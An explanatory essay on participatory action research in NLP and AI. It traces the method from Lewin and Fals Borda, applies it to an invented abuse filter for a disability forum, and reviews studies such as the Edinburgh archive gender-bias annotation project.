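# Participatory action research with affected groups in NLP and AI development: methods, aims and limits

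## What is participatory action research, and how does it differ from asking users?

Participatory action research (PAR) is research in which the people affected by a problem help to define it, study it and act on it. They work with trained researchers through repeated rounds of action and reflection, aiming to change their situation as well as describe it. In the primer *Participatory action research*, Cornish, Breton and colleagues (2023) emphasize experiential knowledge, meaning what people know about a harmful system because they have lived under it. In their account, these people also lead the work, whereas a conventional study would treat them as a source of data.

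Participatory action research developed in factories, literacy classes and disputes over land. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, have only recently begun to borrow from it.

### Origins

Most scholars trace action research to Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who escaped Nazi Germany for the United States in the 1930s. According to *Knowing by Doing* (Hayes, 2014), a textbook chapter on action research in computing, Lewin set out the theory in 1944 and published the first paper on it, "Action research and minority problems", in 1946. He built on the work of the philosopher John Dewey, who held that thought and action cannot be separated. Lewin believed that the way to understand a social situation was to try to change it and see what happened. The review *Community-academic partnerships in HIV-related research* quotes him as writing,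 "Research that produces nothing but books will not suffice".

Participants in early action research studies had less say than the later name "participatory action research" suggests. Between 1939 and 1946, some of Lewin's former doctoral students ran experiments at Harwood, a textile factory in Virginia, where workers joined in group decisions. According to Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017), in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*, those workers supplied data and feedback but did not help to produce the knowledge. The benefits that Lewin's students found in democratic participation included higher productivity, as Cooper, Horne and colleagues (2022) note in *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research*, and a factory owner could want that as much as any worker.

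A more political strand came from Latin America. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire taught adults to read by having them discuss and criticise the conditions they lived in. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, he used "praxis" to mean reflection and action together, and warned that sacrificing either one damages the other. In Colombia, the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda worked in the early 1970s with peasants occupying large estates on the Caribbean coast. Activists from the peasant movement helped set the research questions. Fals Borda and his colleagues then searched local archives and interviewed veterans of earlier land struggles, and an artist turned the testimony into comics. Villagers corrected the sketches, the peasant organisation approved the final version, and readers at peasant assemblies added what they remembered.

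Fals Borda convened an international meeting on this kind of work in Cartagena in April 1977. UNESCO Chair CBRSR's *Continuing the Cartagena Journey* puts the number of delegates at nearly 130. Díaz-Arévalo, in *Orlando Fals Borda's participatory action research*, dates PAR as a worked-out method to the early 1980s and adds that Fals Borda found his own earlier action research ambiguous in concept and method.

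These ideas reached computing in two ways. In Scandinavia in the 1970s, trade unions and researchers drew on action research to give workers a say in the new computer systems at their workplaces. Participatory design grew out of this work. More directly, *The relationship of action research to human-computer interaction* (Hayes, 2011) linked action research to a growing body of computing work on civic problems, and NLP researchers who write about PAR still cite it.

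In the later chapter, Hayes distinguishes technical, practical and emancipatory action research. In technical projects researchers test a theory they already hold, in practical ones they help solve a problem that local people have identified, and in emancipatory ones they help groups recognise and oppose their mistreatment. Her own experience suggests that this choice affects whether the work lasts. She once built a system for managing the behaviour of children with severe disabilities. It fitted educational theory well and pleased her academic audience, but the teachers lacked the resources to keep using it after the project ended. In her judgement, practical and emancipatory projects produce lasting change more reliably but may yield nothing novel enough to interest computing researchers.

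### An invented filter, and the terms it needs

Suppose a company wants software to hide abusive messages on its online forum. Many of the forum's members are disabled. Strangers insult them there, and some disabled members call each other "crip" as a joke among friends.

The developers would start from a *corpus*, a collection of texts, here tens of thousands of old messages. People mark each message as abusive or acceptable. This labelling is *annotation*, and the written rules for it, such as what counts as abuse and what to do about jokes, make up the *annotation scheme*. The developers use the labelled messages to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts new texts into the same categories. They might well build it on a *language model*, a program that can produce text as well as sort it because it has been trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come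 next. If members wrote in several languages, the developers might also use *machine translation*, the automatic conversion of text from one language into another.

*Toward Community-Based Natural Language Processing (CBNLP)* (Pillai, 2023) describes the usual sequence as choosing data, annotating it, selecting and training a model, then evaluating and deploying it, often without involving the people the product should benefit. For the forum, leaving them out could cause problems as early as the annotation stage. If the annotation scheme lists "crip" as a slur, the classifier will tend to hide the jokes along with the insults, however carefully the annotators work. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on who writes the scheme and who decided that the forum needed a filter.

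### The cycle of action and reflection

A PAR project would start before there was any filter to discuss. Cornish and colleagues divide a project into six building blocks, and the first three are building relationships, agreeing on working practices and reaching a common understanding of the issue. People then gather material, analyse it together, and plan and take action. The early steps can be slow. When Hayes worked with an after-school technology programme in Atlanta, she wanted to bring it back into line with the national model, but the local leaders thought the model would not suit their children. She spent several months on fieldwork before they could write down a shared aim.

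From there the work repeats in a cycle. In the version given by *African Primary Care Research*, a guide to the method for health researchers, participants observe and reflect on their own experience, agree on what they have learnt, and plan an action to test it. A shorter version, from the action researcher Ernest Stringer, is "look, think, act". *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues, 2023), from one of the NLP projects that do use the name PAR, separates the phases by their tasks. During action, people build relationships and carry out activities together. During reflection, they examine the research design, its ethics, the knowledge gained and their accountability to one another, and towards the end they also ask how well the collaboration has worked.

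On the forum, a group of disabled members might spend a month logging messages that hurt them and their own messages that moderators removed, then sort the log with the researchers. If they found that most of the harm came from a few accounts, in private messages, and that nobody answered complaints, their first action would be to set up a new complaints procedure. In the next round of reflection, they would assess whether it had helped. In a second cycle, the group might write an annotation scheme that treats "crip" differently depending on who says it to whom, and test a classifier in one part of the forum. After seeing its mistakes, they could revise the scheme or all decide that a filter is the wrong remedy.

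The action also tests the research. Hayes reports that action researchers judge their knowledge largely by whether the solution works for the people who have the problem. They describe the setting and process in enough detail for others, such as members of a different forum, to judge which parts they could use, but they do not promise that the solution will work for everyone else.

### What other approaches would do with the filter

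*User testing* would come much later. The company builds the filter, then invites some members to try it and asks whether the notice that replaces a hidden message is clear. This is part of user-centred design, which *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) summarises as designers turning to end users to find out their needs and to evaluate designs. The testers may improve the filter a great deal, but they do not get to ask whether abuse on the forum is a problem that a filter can solve.

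*Paid annotation* involves people more directly in building the system without giving them more control over it. The company could hire disabled annotators, and their judgements would shape what the classifier learns. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients and project managers usually choose the values behind the labels. An annotator who disagrees with the rule on "crip" still has to apply it.

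Designers who practise *value sensitive design* would first list everyone with a stake in the filter. That includes direct stakeholders, who use the forum, and indirect ones, such as a person who never logs in but whom members gossip about. The designers would then work out which values the filter affects, such as safety, privacy and freedom to joke, and try to build it with those values in mind. They may consult widely, but the method does not require them to hand over any decisions. It combines easily with other methods. Gromann and colleagues, for example, used it inside their PAR project to decide which groups to invite.

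*Participatory design* is much closer to PAR. Members, moderators and designers would make prototypes together in workshops, and might end up with a tool that each group on the forum can adjust for itself. A core principle is mutual learning, which Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, explain as designers learning how people work now while those people learn what the technology could do. The main difference is that participatory designers and their partners shape a system and the practices around it, while partners in PAR, under the distinction Delgado and colleagues make, shape the research itself, from the questions to the interpretation of results.

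*Community-based participatory research*, which developed largely in public health, is the hardest approach to distinguish from PAR. Its practitioners partner with a community rather than a set of individuals, and commit to it for the long term. On the forum, they might work for years with an association of disabled people on problems it had named, and report the findings back to its members. A PAR project could look exactly the same, although a smaller or looser group could also run one. The distinction between action research, participatory design and community-based research is not clear-cut, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in their review of 47 computing projects carried out with communities, so what people did on a project is a better guide than its label.

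### How much power participants hold

The best-known tool for making that judgement is Arnstein's (1969) *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which predates the AI work. Officials in American federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes spoke warmly of involving residents, and Arnstein ranked what they offered by how much power residents gained.

The ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation, because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the people they invite. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, count as tokenism, because people can hear and speak, and under placation can advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain real power at partnership, where they can negotiate, and gain more through delegated power and citizen control, where they hold most of the seats or manage the programme outright.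 Without a redistribution of power, Arnstein argued, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and lets officials claim that they considered every side. French students made the same point with a poster that conjugates the verb "participate" but ends with "they profit".

Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification. The ladder also suggests that higher is always better, which is open to doubt, since the forum's members may not want to run a software project. Delgado and colleagues adapted the idea for AI without that judgement and distinguished four modes of participation. Developers *consult* people when they collect their preferences, *include* people by letting them deliberate over options fixed in advance, and *collaborate* with people when both sides create the candidate designs. People *own* a project when they both shape the process and decide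 the outcome.

A project can be placed on this scale by asking four questions. Is participation needed because it gives better results, or because those who bear the consequences have a right to a say? What is open to decision? Who is involved, and who chose them? What form does the participation take?

| Mode | Why | What is open | Who | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | To reduce complaints | The wording of the notice on hidden messages | Whoever answers an invitation | One survey |
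| Include | To find a setting that members accept | A choice among three settings made by the developers | Members picked by the company | A group discussion, after which the company decides |
| Collaborate | To get rules that fit how members talk | The annotation scheme, and how many jokes to lose for each insult caught | Members and their association | Workshops over several months |
| Own | Because members live with the result | Whether to have a filter, and how to study the question | The association, which invites the researchers | Members run the project and have the last word |

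Real projects seldom fit into one row. A company may collaborate on the screen design but only consult on the underlying model. By its own definition, PAR belongs at or near the bottom of the table, since Delgado and colleagues give the joint framing of research questions and methods as an example of ownership, but a project that calls itself PAR may not get that far.

Few AI projects call themselves participatory action research (PAR). Pillai wrote in 2023 that the kind of community involvement long familiar in public health had not yet caught on in NLP. Delgado and colleagues gathered 80 papers on participation in AI design, searching first for "participatory design" and "co-design", and found that most described consultation. Many projects borrow a part of PAR, such as a workshop or an advisory group, but leave out the repeated cycles or the shared choice of question. The phrase "participatory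 AI" is looser still. Elmqvist and colleagues use it for their own framework, which builds on Scandinavian participatory design, but they acknowledge that the wider field includes legal requirements to consult civil society, inclusive data labelling and co-design. Evidence about participatory AI in general therefore applies to PAR only where the practices match. We can learn very little about PAR from a study of a one-off user survey, but perhaps a lot from a study of a group that spent a year writing and revising its own annotation scheme, whatever the project was called.

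## Why involve affected groups in research on language technology?

People who involve affected groups in work on language technology may want better knowledge of the harms a system causes, a better system, or a fairer share of power over what developers build. On the invented forum, disabled members who log the filter's mistakes give the researchers knowledge of its harms. If the developers retrain the classifier on that log, the members also get a better filter. They gain power only if they can require the developers to retrain it, or can switch the filter off.

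A project can achieve one of these aims without the others. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac et al., 2022) describes how large American companies took up participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, involving end users to raise quality and save time and money. Customers got a somewhat better product, but the users who helped design it did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

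The aims can also conflict. To distinguish a joke from an insult, the forum's filter would need data on whether the person who wrote "crip" is disabled. The developers could train a second classifier to guess this from old messages, and the filter would then hide fewer jokes. Many members might still reject the classifier, because it would give the company a list of people it believed to be disabled.

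Birhane and colleagues recount how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language over ten days in 2018, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community then kept the recordings from outside companies. It argued that sharing them would let people with no connection to the language shape its future, and insisted that Māori should build any technology based on the data and be its main beneficiaries. Someone who cares mostly about accurate speech recognition may see that refusal as a drawback. In other cases, accuracy does not help the people concerned. Birhane and colleagues point out that computer vision systems used to target refugees harm them however well the systems perform.

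### What researchers on "bias" left out

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) asked NLP researchers to start from the lived experience of affected communities. They had surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process written text, comparing the harm each paper gave as its motive with the harm its technique measured or reduced. They found the papers by searching the field's main archive for work available before May 2020, following citations, and checking the leading conferences in neighbouring fields.

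Researchers have distinguished two broad types of harm. A system causes *allocational* harm when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for instance by rejecting job applicants from one group. It causes *representational* harm when it demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that the group exists.

In 16% of the papers, the motive for studying bias was vague or absent, and 32% showed no apparent moral concern, often treating bias as something that made a system perform worse. Even papers with a clear motive often failed to explain who would suffer, or how. Allocational harm was among the stated motives in 21% of the papers, but only four papers offered a way to measure or reduce it. Nearly all the papers looked for the source of bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in the data. Few examined earlier decisions, such as how to define the task or what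 to tell the annotators.

Blodgett and colleagues illustrated the problem with African-American English. Researchers had found that several language tools work less well on it, and that classifiers for offensive posts rate tweets written in it as more offensive than other tweets. Of the six papers they discussed, four treated the gap purely as a difference in performance, including two that Blodgett had co-written. The other two also considered what might happen to the speakers, who could have their posts removed or feel pressure to change how they write. None of the six drew on research into how Americans judge this variety of English and the people who speak it. Listeners have long dismissed it as bad English, which has disadvantaged its speakers in school, in court and when looking for housing. Error rates alone do not show that a classifier adds to this disadvantage when it marks their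 tweets as offensive.

The survey led to three recommendations. Researchers should read the work outside NLP on language and social hierarchy, state plainly why a system's behaviour is harmful and to whom, and engage with the lived experience of affected communities while rethinking the balance of power between those communities and technologists. Blodgett and colleagues repeated the criticism that people who propose the usual technical remedies, such as collecting new data, assume that the system should exist and leave the decisions with technologists. The alternatives they pointed to included participatory action research in education and in work to document and reclaim languages.

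These figures describe the field in 2020. Ziems and colleagues still judged in 2026 that most end users have relatively little control over the design of language models.

The survey by Blodgett and colleagues is good evidence that NLP researchers often failed to say whom bias hurts. It is weaker evidence for involving affected groups, because it did not compare projects that had involved them with projects that had not. Some of what the surveyed papers lacked had already been published, including decades of research on African-American English. A case for involving affected groups therefore needs a reason to think that they know things researchers could not have learned by reading.

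### The argument from social position

Feminist philosophers of science supplied such a reason. Applied to language technology, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's social position shapes what they notice.
2. People whom a system harms notice harms that others miss.
3. Joint inquiry can bring out what they have noticed.
4. Researchers who work with them will therefore find more than researchers who do not.

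The claim that position shapes what people notice owes much to Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988), which attacked the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. Haraway argued that every observer sees from a particular place and should be answerable for what they see from there. She also rejected the relativist view that all perspectives are equally good, because she thought relativists perform the same trick by claiming to be everywhere equally. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020), which proposed PAR as part of a method for NLP research, extended the point to text. Anything people write records an interpretation from some time, place and worldview, so a corpus is never a neutral sample of the world.

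Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explained why ordinary scientific method does not expose assumptions that all researchers share. When different teams repeat an experiment, they can spot the values on which they differ because one team's results will stand out, but they have no such way to spot a shared assumption. This should worry researchers in a field whose members resemble one another. Havens and colleagues cite British statistics for 2018/19 in which white men without a disability were overwhelmingly the dominant group among students of computing subjects. If a group of annotators has never heard "crip" used as a joke among friends, they may still agree that it is a slur after checking one another's work repeatedly.

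The claim has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, feminist philosophers do not hold that gender affects simple knowledge such as "grass is green". Social position presumably matters a great deal in judging whether a message is demeaning, but hardly at all in counting its words.

### Who notices a harm

Harding went on to make the stronger claim that the lives of marginalised people are a better place to start asking questions. In one of her examples, taken from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women's cooking, cleaning and care freed men in ruling groups to work with abstract ideas. The better the women did it, the less those men saw it as work. Scholars who began from women's lives asked why this work fell to women and how this affected the economy and the state.

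*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) makes a similar case for AI. A Black woman in the United States may recognise that the phrase "Strong Black Woman" can carry a harmful stereotype, while others hear only praise. If she is one of five annotators and the developers settle disagreements by majority vote, her label disappears from the data.

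Yet people may not know that a system harms them, as Havens and colleagues concede about systems whose workings are hidden. A job applicant rejected by a program cannot compare that decision with the treatment of other applicants. Havens and colleagues also describe an experiment in which women who received a questionnaire that used "he" for everyone gave themselves lower scores on two measures of motivation than women who received a gender-neutral version. No single respondent could have reported this effect, which researchers saw by comparing the two groups. People can also struggle to recognise a known harm in their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many women who know that women in general are disadvantaged have difficulty seeing that they are too.

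Standpoint theorists, the philosophers in Harding's tradition, have a partial answer. They hold that a standpoint has to be achieved, and Fazelpour and Fleisher describe it as a set of concepts, habits of attention and skills that people develop by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it. Belonging to the group is not enough, and outsiders can acquire the standpoint if they join in that work with its members. Haraway likewise warned against romanticising the view from below, which she thought took as much skill as using any scientific instrument. On this account, one disabled member who answers the company's invitation may have little to say about patterns of abuse, while an association that has discussed them for years may have a lot. Researchers who accept this account can no longer expect insight from everyone whom a system harms.

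It also leaves open whose standpoint to trust. The philosopher Helen Longino objected that standpoint theorists cannot settle this without arguing in a circle, because choosing a standpoint would already require one they trust. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw objected that forms of inequality intersect, so women of different races or sexual orientations do not share one oppression that they all understand. Harding accepted that women's lives are in important respects opposed to each other. Disabled people on the forum would also disagree with each other. A man who had "crip" shouted at him throughout his schooldays may want the word gone, even among friends.

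According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most standpoint theorists no longer grant any group automatic authority. They claim only that its members sometimes have an advantage on particular problems, much as mechanics know more than drivers about what is wrong with a car. I think this is the right version to rely on, and it works fairly well even when members disagree. The developers can learn from the forum's members that "crip" has two uses even if the members don't agree on what to do about it, although it then becomes more pressing to decide who may speak for the group.

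### Pooling what people know

If some members of a group have noticed a harm, there is some reason to think that joint inquiry will bring it out. Fazelpour and Fleisher summarise research on groups in which people from similar backgrounds assumed that they all knew the same things, and so failed to share important information. People in more diverse groups expected differences, prepared for disagreement and exchanged information more thoroughly. This benefit depends on members feeling able to speak up, and on the task being complex or uncertain enough for their differences to matter. A long PAR project with repeated rounds of reflection might create those conditions, but a single afternoon meeting at the company's offices, chaired by its head of engineering, probably would not.

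Even people who see a harm clearly may not know what causes it. Speakers of African-American English might notice that a platform keeps removing their posts, but from the outside they could not tell whether the cause was the training data, the threshold for removal or malicious complaints from other users. Blodgett and colleagues cite an experiment that revealed one cause. Annotators were significantly less likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive when researchers first told them about possible differences of dialect. Finding this out required access to annotators and a controlled comparison.

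In Harding's view, the problems and agenda for research come from marginalised lives, while the solutions often lie in the beliefs and activities of policymakers. PAR fits this division reasonably well, because its practitioners pool both kinds of knowledge and treat neither as final. Havens and colleagues ask researchers and stakeholders to study the social setting together, and reject the idea that researchers are experts who bring a system to stakeholders. On the forum, the members might say that the filter singles them out, and the developers might reply that its error rate is the same for everyone. Both claims need to be checked against the logs. Even if the error rates are equal, the members may still be right that a wrongly hidden message harms them more, since the forum is where they meet their friends.

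Pooling knowledge places what Birhane and colleagues call an "epistemic burden" on everyone involved, because members have to learn enough about the technology to question it and developers have to learn enough about the members' lives. It also fails if the company will not show anyone how the filter works.

The argument gives good reason to expect that researchers who work with affected people will find more harms where those harms depend on meaning and context, but much weaker reason where the harms show up only in statistics. Its supporters can also point to evidence from outside computing. Harding began from the success of feminist researchers in exposing sexist assumptions that conventional biology and social science had missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that scientists who studied the shortage of women in science from a feminist standpoint produced theories that fitted the evidence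 better than those of other researchers. But these researchers were scholars, so their success supports starting from marginalised lives more directly than it supports sharing the work with people outside universities. Harding herself remarked that Hegel reasoned from the position of the slave without having been one. Better knowledge of harms also need not produce a better system, and whether it does requires separate evidence.

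### A say in what governs them

A company could accept everything so far, ask the forum's members what they know, and then decide alone. The argument for giving them a share in the decision requires a different premise, that people should have a say in what governs them whether or not it improves the result. A filter governs the forum's members in a small way because it controls which of their messages other people see.

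*Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito, 2025) defines epistemic autonomy as a person's ability to govern knowledge about themselves. It conveys the harm of violating that autonomy through six stories from two trans women, one an online administrator and the other a researcher. Two people's stories cannot establish how common the harm is, but they can help explain what researchers owe to the people they study, and that duty would hold even if the harm were rare.

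The main objection to the democratic argument is that nobody elected the participants. The organisers chose them, and the rest of the group cannot remove them if they decide badly. Birhane and colleagues favour participation, but they write that an exercise convened by a private company cannot stand in for a democracy, where citizens hold rights and decision-makers answer to them. Invitations also never reach everyone, and the people they miss are typically the worst off, such as those who read with difficulty, have no spare time or do not belong to the right networks. The appearance of participation has also been used to claim legitimacy for colonial government, as when British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs in the 1920s.

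The objection is a strong argument against treating a workshop as a mandate, but a much weaker defence of the usual alternative, in which developers make the same decisions. Nobody elected the developers either, and few of them have to live with the results. People also need no mandate to speak only for themselves, as when a woman refuses to let a company train a classifier on her messages. Participants do need one to make rules for others, and how strong it must be should depend on what is at stake. The forum's disabled members could reasonably settle the rule on "crip" through their association, and revise it if other members complained. If the police wanted to use the same classifier to decide whom to investigate, the approval of a dozen workshop participants would count for very little, and the decision would belong with a legislature and the courts.

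## What does it ask a technical researcher to do differently?

Researchers who want to give affected people a say have to work out whom to approach and at what stage. Critics of NLP had urged them to engage with communities, but Havens and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this advice left out how to identify the relevant people. They proposed a procedure with three activities: examining power relations, explaining which bias the research is about, and applying NLP methods. Conventional technical training covers only the last of these. They recommend doing all three in parallel, because what researchers learn from one affects the others.

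### From stakeholders to software

The researcher starts by listing the stakeholders in five groups: the researchers, the people who produced the data, the institutions that give access to it, the people represented in it, and the people who use it. On the invented forum, members produced the old messages and the company gives access to them. People the messages insult or gossip about are represented in them, and the moderators are among the users. One person can belong to several groups.

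For each group, the researcher notes who dominates the setting, who is minoritized in it, and any limits to that judgement. Both terms describe a position in a particular setting, so one person can hold both. For example, a disabled moderator can delete other members' messages and still face insults from strangers. The researcher should also consider differences within each group, since a disabled woman may face abuse that a disabled man does not.

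The researcher then carries out PAR with representatives of all five groups, starting from the perspective of minoritized people but giving every group's insights equal weight. This work should allow the researcher to answer four "power relations questions", which Havens and colleagues adapted from Niamh Moore's work on feminist community archives:

1. Who or what does the research include?
2. Who or what does it exclude?
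3. How will it define knowledge?
4. Who has agency, and who can be empowered?

How researchers answer the question about knowledge affects how they handle labels. They will treat disagreement between annotators as error if they think each message has one correct label, but if they regard a label as one person's reading at a particular time, they will record who applied it and under what instructions, and may publish the disagreements.

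Researchers also have to define the bias they are studying and explain how it relates to other kinds, with help from scholars who specialise in it. Havens and colleagues want them to do this through case studies, each tied to one time, place and group. Researchers begin with hypotheses and revise them after interviews and observation. They also consider what good or harm the work might do outside the case, and may conclude that it is best not to build a system.

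If researchers do go ahead, they report any known biases in the algorithms they reuse, publish the instructions they gave to annotators, and work out with minoritized stakeholders how to test the result for bias. Havens and colleagues regard no text as neutral, so they do not expect anyone to eliminate bias. They suggest that researchers consider making bias visible as well as trying to reduce it.

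### Data statements and data biographies

Researchers record much of this work in two documents. One is the *data statement*, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 to describe an NLP dataset. Under fixed headings, the dataset's creators explain why they chose the texts, what variety of language the texts are in, who wrote and annotated them, and in what circumstances. Developers elsewhere can then judge whether a system trained on the data would suit their own setting, and whom the data leave out. Developers reading a statement for the forum's messages would learn that many writers were disabled people joking with friends, and that a classifier trained on those jokes might misread the same words in a school playground.

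A *data biography*, a format Heather Krause described in 2019, records who collected a dataset and who owns it, where the collectors gathered and stored the data, and when, how and why they did so. Havens and colleagues ask for one when researchers cannot carry out PAR with some of the stakeholders. It supplies part of the context that those people might have given in person.

It is a poor substitute in other respects. A researcher may learn from it why an archivist described a woman in a certain way in 1900, but not whether she would have objected. It is also much less work than finding people and winning their trust. Because Havens and colleagues give no test for when someone counts as unavailable, a researcher who is short of time could write a biography instead of contacting someone who could be reached.

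### The Edinburgh catalogue

Havens and colleagues tried the procedure on the online catalogue of the University of Edinburgh's archive, where staff write short descriptions of letters, photographs and other items so that visitors can find them. The researchers extracted descriptions covering 1,231 collections, a total of 966,763 words. Cataloguing there goes back to the sixteenth century, and some of the material dates from the first century AD.

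The researchers met the archive's staff before extracting anything, and again after a trial run on a single collection. At the first meeting, they found that the staff were already challenging the language they had inherited. The staff had no systematic way of measuring bias in the catalogue, so a classifier that detected it might be useful to them. They had also concluded that people who do not identify as male were underrepresented in the collections, so the project concentrated on gender. In a group discussion, employees with one to more than twenty years' experience talked about bias and whether a description can be neutral.

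Only current staff and the researchers took part. Former employees, who had written many of the descriptions, did not, and neither did the people described, many of whom were long dead. The researchers had not yet found visitors to take part, though they still planned to.

To make up for the absences, the researchers began a data biography and looked into the history of cataloguing rules. The Library of Congress Subject Headings, a standard list of topics, once used "Jewish Question" where it now has "Jews". The researchers hoped to compare the date of a description with the rules in force at the time, and so find offensive terms that a cataloguer had probably taken from the rules. People named in the catalogue kept some influence, because the archive removes or anonymises information if they, or someone connected to them, ask it to. The researchers undertook to do the same, but this only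 helps people who know that the entry exists.

These gaps made the method partly a historical study and partly a collaboration with professionals. Archivists are an odd choice of partner for research that is supposed to start from minoritized people, since they decide how everyone else appears in the catalogue. The procedure allows for this, because a woman who works as an archivist can be minoritized as a woman and powerful as a cataloguer. It is less clear what the project offered to people neglected in the catalogue. The researchers listed people who do not identify as male as those who could be empowered, then left themselves a note to provide examples of how the project would empower them.

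### What the archivists changed

The next stage was annotation. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2022) reported in *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation* that annotators had applied a scheme of eleven labels to 399,957 words of the catalogue. The team hired four PhD students with experience in gender studies or archives, paying them £18.52 an hour when the minimum wage was £9.50. The students and a lead annotator from the project produced 55,260 annotations.

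One of the labels, "Omission", came from the archivists. In group interviews, they said they had noticed gender bias in the catalogue, which gave readers less information about women than about men. One description of a group portrait names Laurencin, Apollinaire and Picasso, and mentions "his mistress". A program that searched for slurs would miss this omission. "Omission" became the most common of the labels for bias that depends on context, and Havens and colleagues write that they would not have known how much omissions mattered without consulting the archivists.

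This is good evidence that participation changed what the researchers measured, but their count of omissions is less reliable. Two annotators marked a partial name as an omission unless the full name appeared in the same description, while another accepted it if the full name appeared anywhere in the collection. Agreement between annotators on "Omission" was at most 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The annotators never used the label "Non-binary". The researchers had included it so that the scheme would cover all genders, and they warn that the catalogue may well describe people who would have identified as non-binary. All the annotators were women, partly because of who applied for the job, and the researchers left involving trans and gender-diverse people to future work.

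In the doctoral thesis *Recalibrating machine learning for social biases*, Havens (2024) used the annotations to train classifiers and argued for acknowledging social biases in data instead of trying to remove them. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Bach and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop in which staff examined the classifiers' output and the labels behind it. Ten of the fourteen people invited took part.

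The staff found a bias in the project's own annotation scheme. The label "Occupation" covered only job titles, so annotators had marked "surgeon" but not "housekeeping". When a participant asked why, the researchers had to accept that they had repeated the neglect of women's work with a label meant to expose it. Other participants feared that the project would lead to the removal of gendered words. In old records, "Mrs." and a surname may be all that identifies a woman. One participant had used that title to trace the wife in a painting of a married couple, whose money had helped the couple build a large art collection. The researchers explained that they wanted to draw attention to such words and had no plan to delete them.

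Staff also raised a problem that no data biography could settle. A person in the archive's records had called themselves a "Highland traveler", a term now considered derogatory. A current member of that community had asked the archive to use "Gypsy Roma Traveler" instead. One archivist wondered whether the living community or the person in the record should decide. The group preferred to keep as many terms as possible and explain them, although they disliked how clumsy this would make the descriptions.

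By the time anyone questioned "Occupation", the researchers had finished annotating and had trained their classifiers. In a full PAR cycle they would have gone back to change the label and retrain the classifiers. Havens and colleagues recommend that future projects make this kind of revision. The archive's staff did get some of the credit. Rachel Hosker, whose team had worked with the researchers from the start, co-wrote the conference paper *Collaboration Across the Archival and Computational Sciences* with Havens and colleagues. The project has also produced teaching material. Havens's *Publications* lists guides and data from 2024 that students can use to train a classifier on the catalogue's omissions and stereotypes.

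### Two wider sets of demands

The Edinburgh procedure covers documents and power in detail but includes little about what happens once a system is in use. Two other guides cover more of a researcher's work. Caselli, Cibin and colleagues (2021) drew up the nine principles in *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing* from a discussion between designers and NLP specialists. They derived six of them from two invented stories based on situations they knew. *COACT*, a University of Cambridge roadmap by Petti, Claus and colleagues, divides a project into planning, fieldwork, development, deployment and maintenance. Petti and colleagues compiled it from a review of publications in English, without working directly with affected communities, and say the next step is to test it in real projects.

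*Choice of problem.* In one of the invented stories, a researcher called Mario helps a Romanian village of about 600 people run a radio station. The licence requires the station to broadcast around the clock, but the volunteers cannot fill the time. Mario suggests using GPT-3, an early large language model, but it cannot write the villagers' Ukrainian dialect and produces prejudiced text about them. A newer model might write better, but Mario would still have chosen the remedy himself. The villagers might have preferred to fill the night with music or ask for a different licence.

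Caselli and colleagues expect conflict as well as consensus in participatory design, and warn that a community may take shape only during the project. Researchers therefore can't realistically list every stakeholder on the first day. Havens and colleagues planned to keep revising their list until the research ended. Funding also limits which problems researchers can choose. In the other story, a doctoral student, Katie, wants to make her software easier for trade unions to interpret, but her funder will pay only if she changes her topic. Caselli and colleagues expect researchers to mediate between such interests, but don't say what Katie should do if the funder won't compromise.

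Petti and colleagues recommend that researchers study local needs and look for existing tools and projects before proposing anything new. They cite M-PESA, a mobile money service with 51 million customers, whose designers began with workshops in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. This is a fair example of the value of asking locally, but a weak example of future customers choosing the problem, because the participants they list are banks, regulators, charities and suppliers.

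Caselli and colleagues ask researchers to stop separating language data from the people who speak the language, and to stop treating community involvement as another way to scrape text. Their April 2021 search of the field's main archive for the word "community" returned 100 papers. Only nine described any engagement with a community of speakers, and the speakers had no direct part in designing the technology in any of them. A one-word search will have missed some relevant work, but the result fits what other surveys of the period found.

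Before collecting data, researchers have to explain how they will use the data and what the risks are. Petti and colleagues add that researchers should agree with the community on who owns the data and how the data will be used and stored, preferably in writing and in whatever language suits the community. The community should have access to the data and keep control over their use. For the forum, the company would have to ask members before using their old messages, even if its terms of service already allowed it to.

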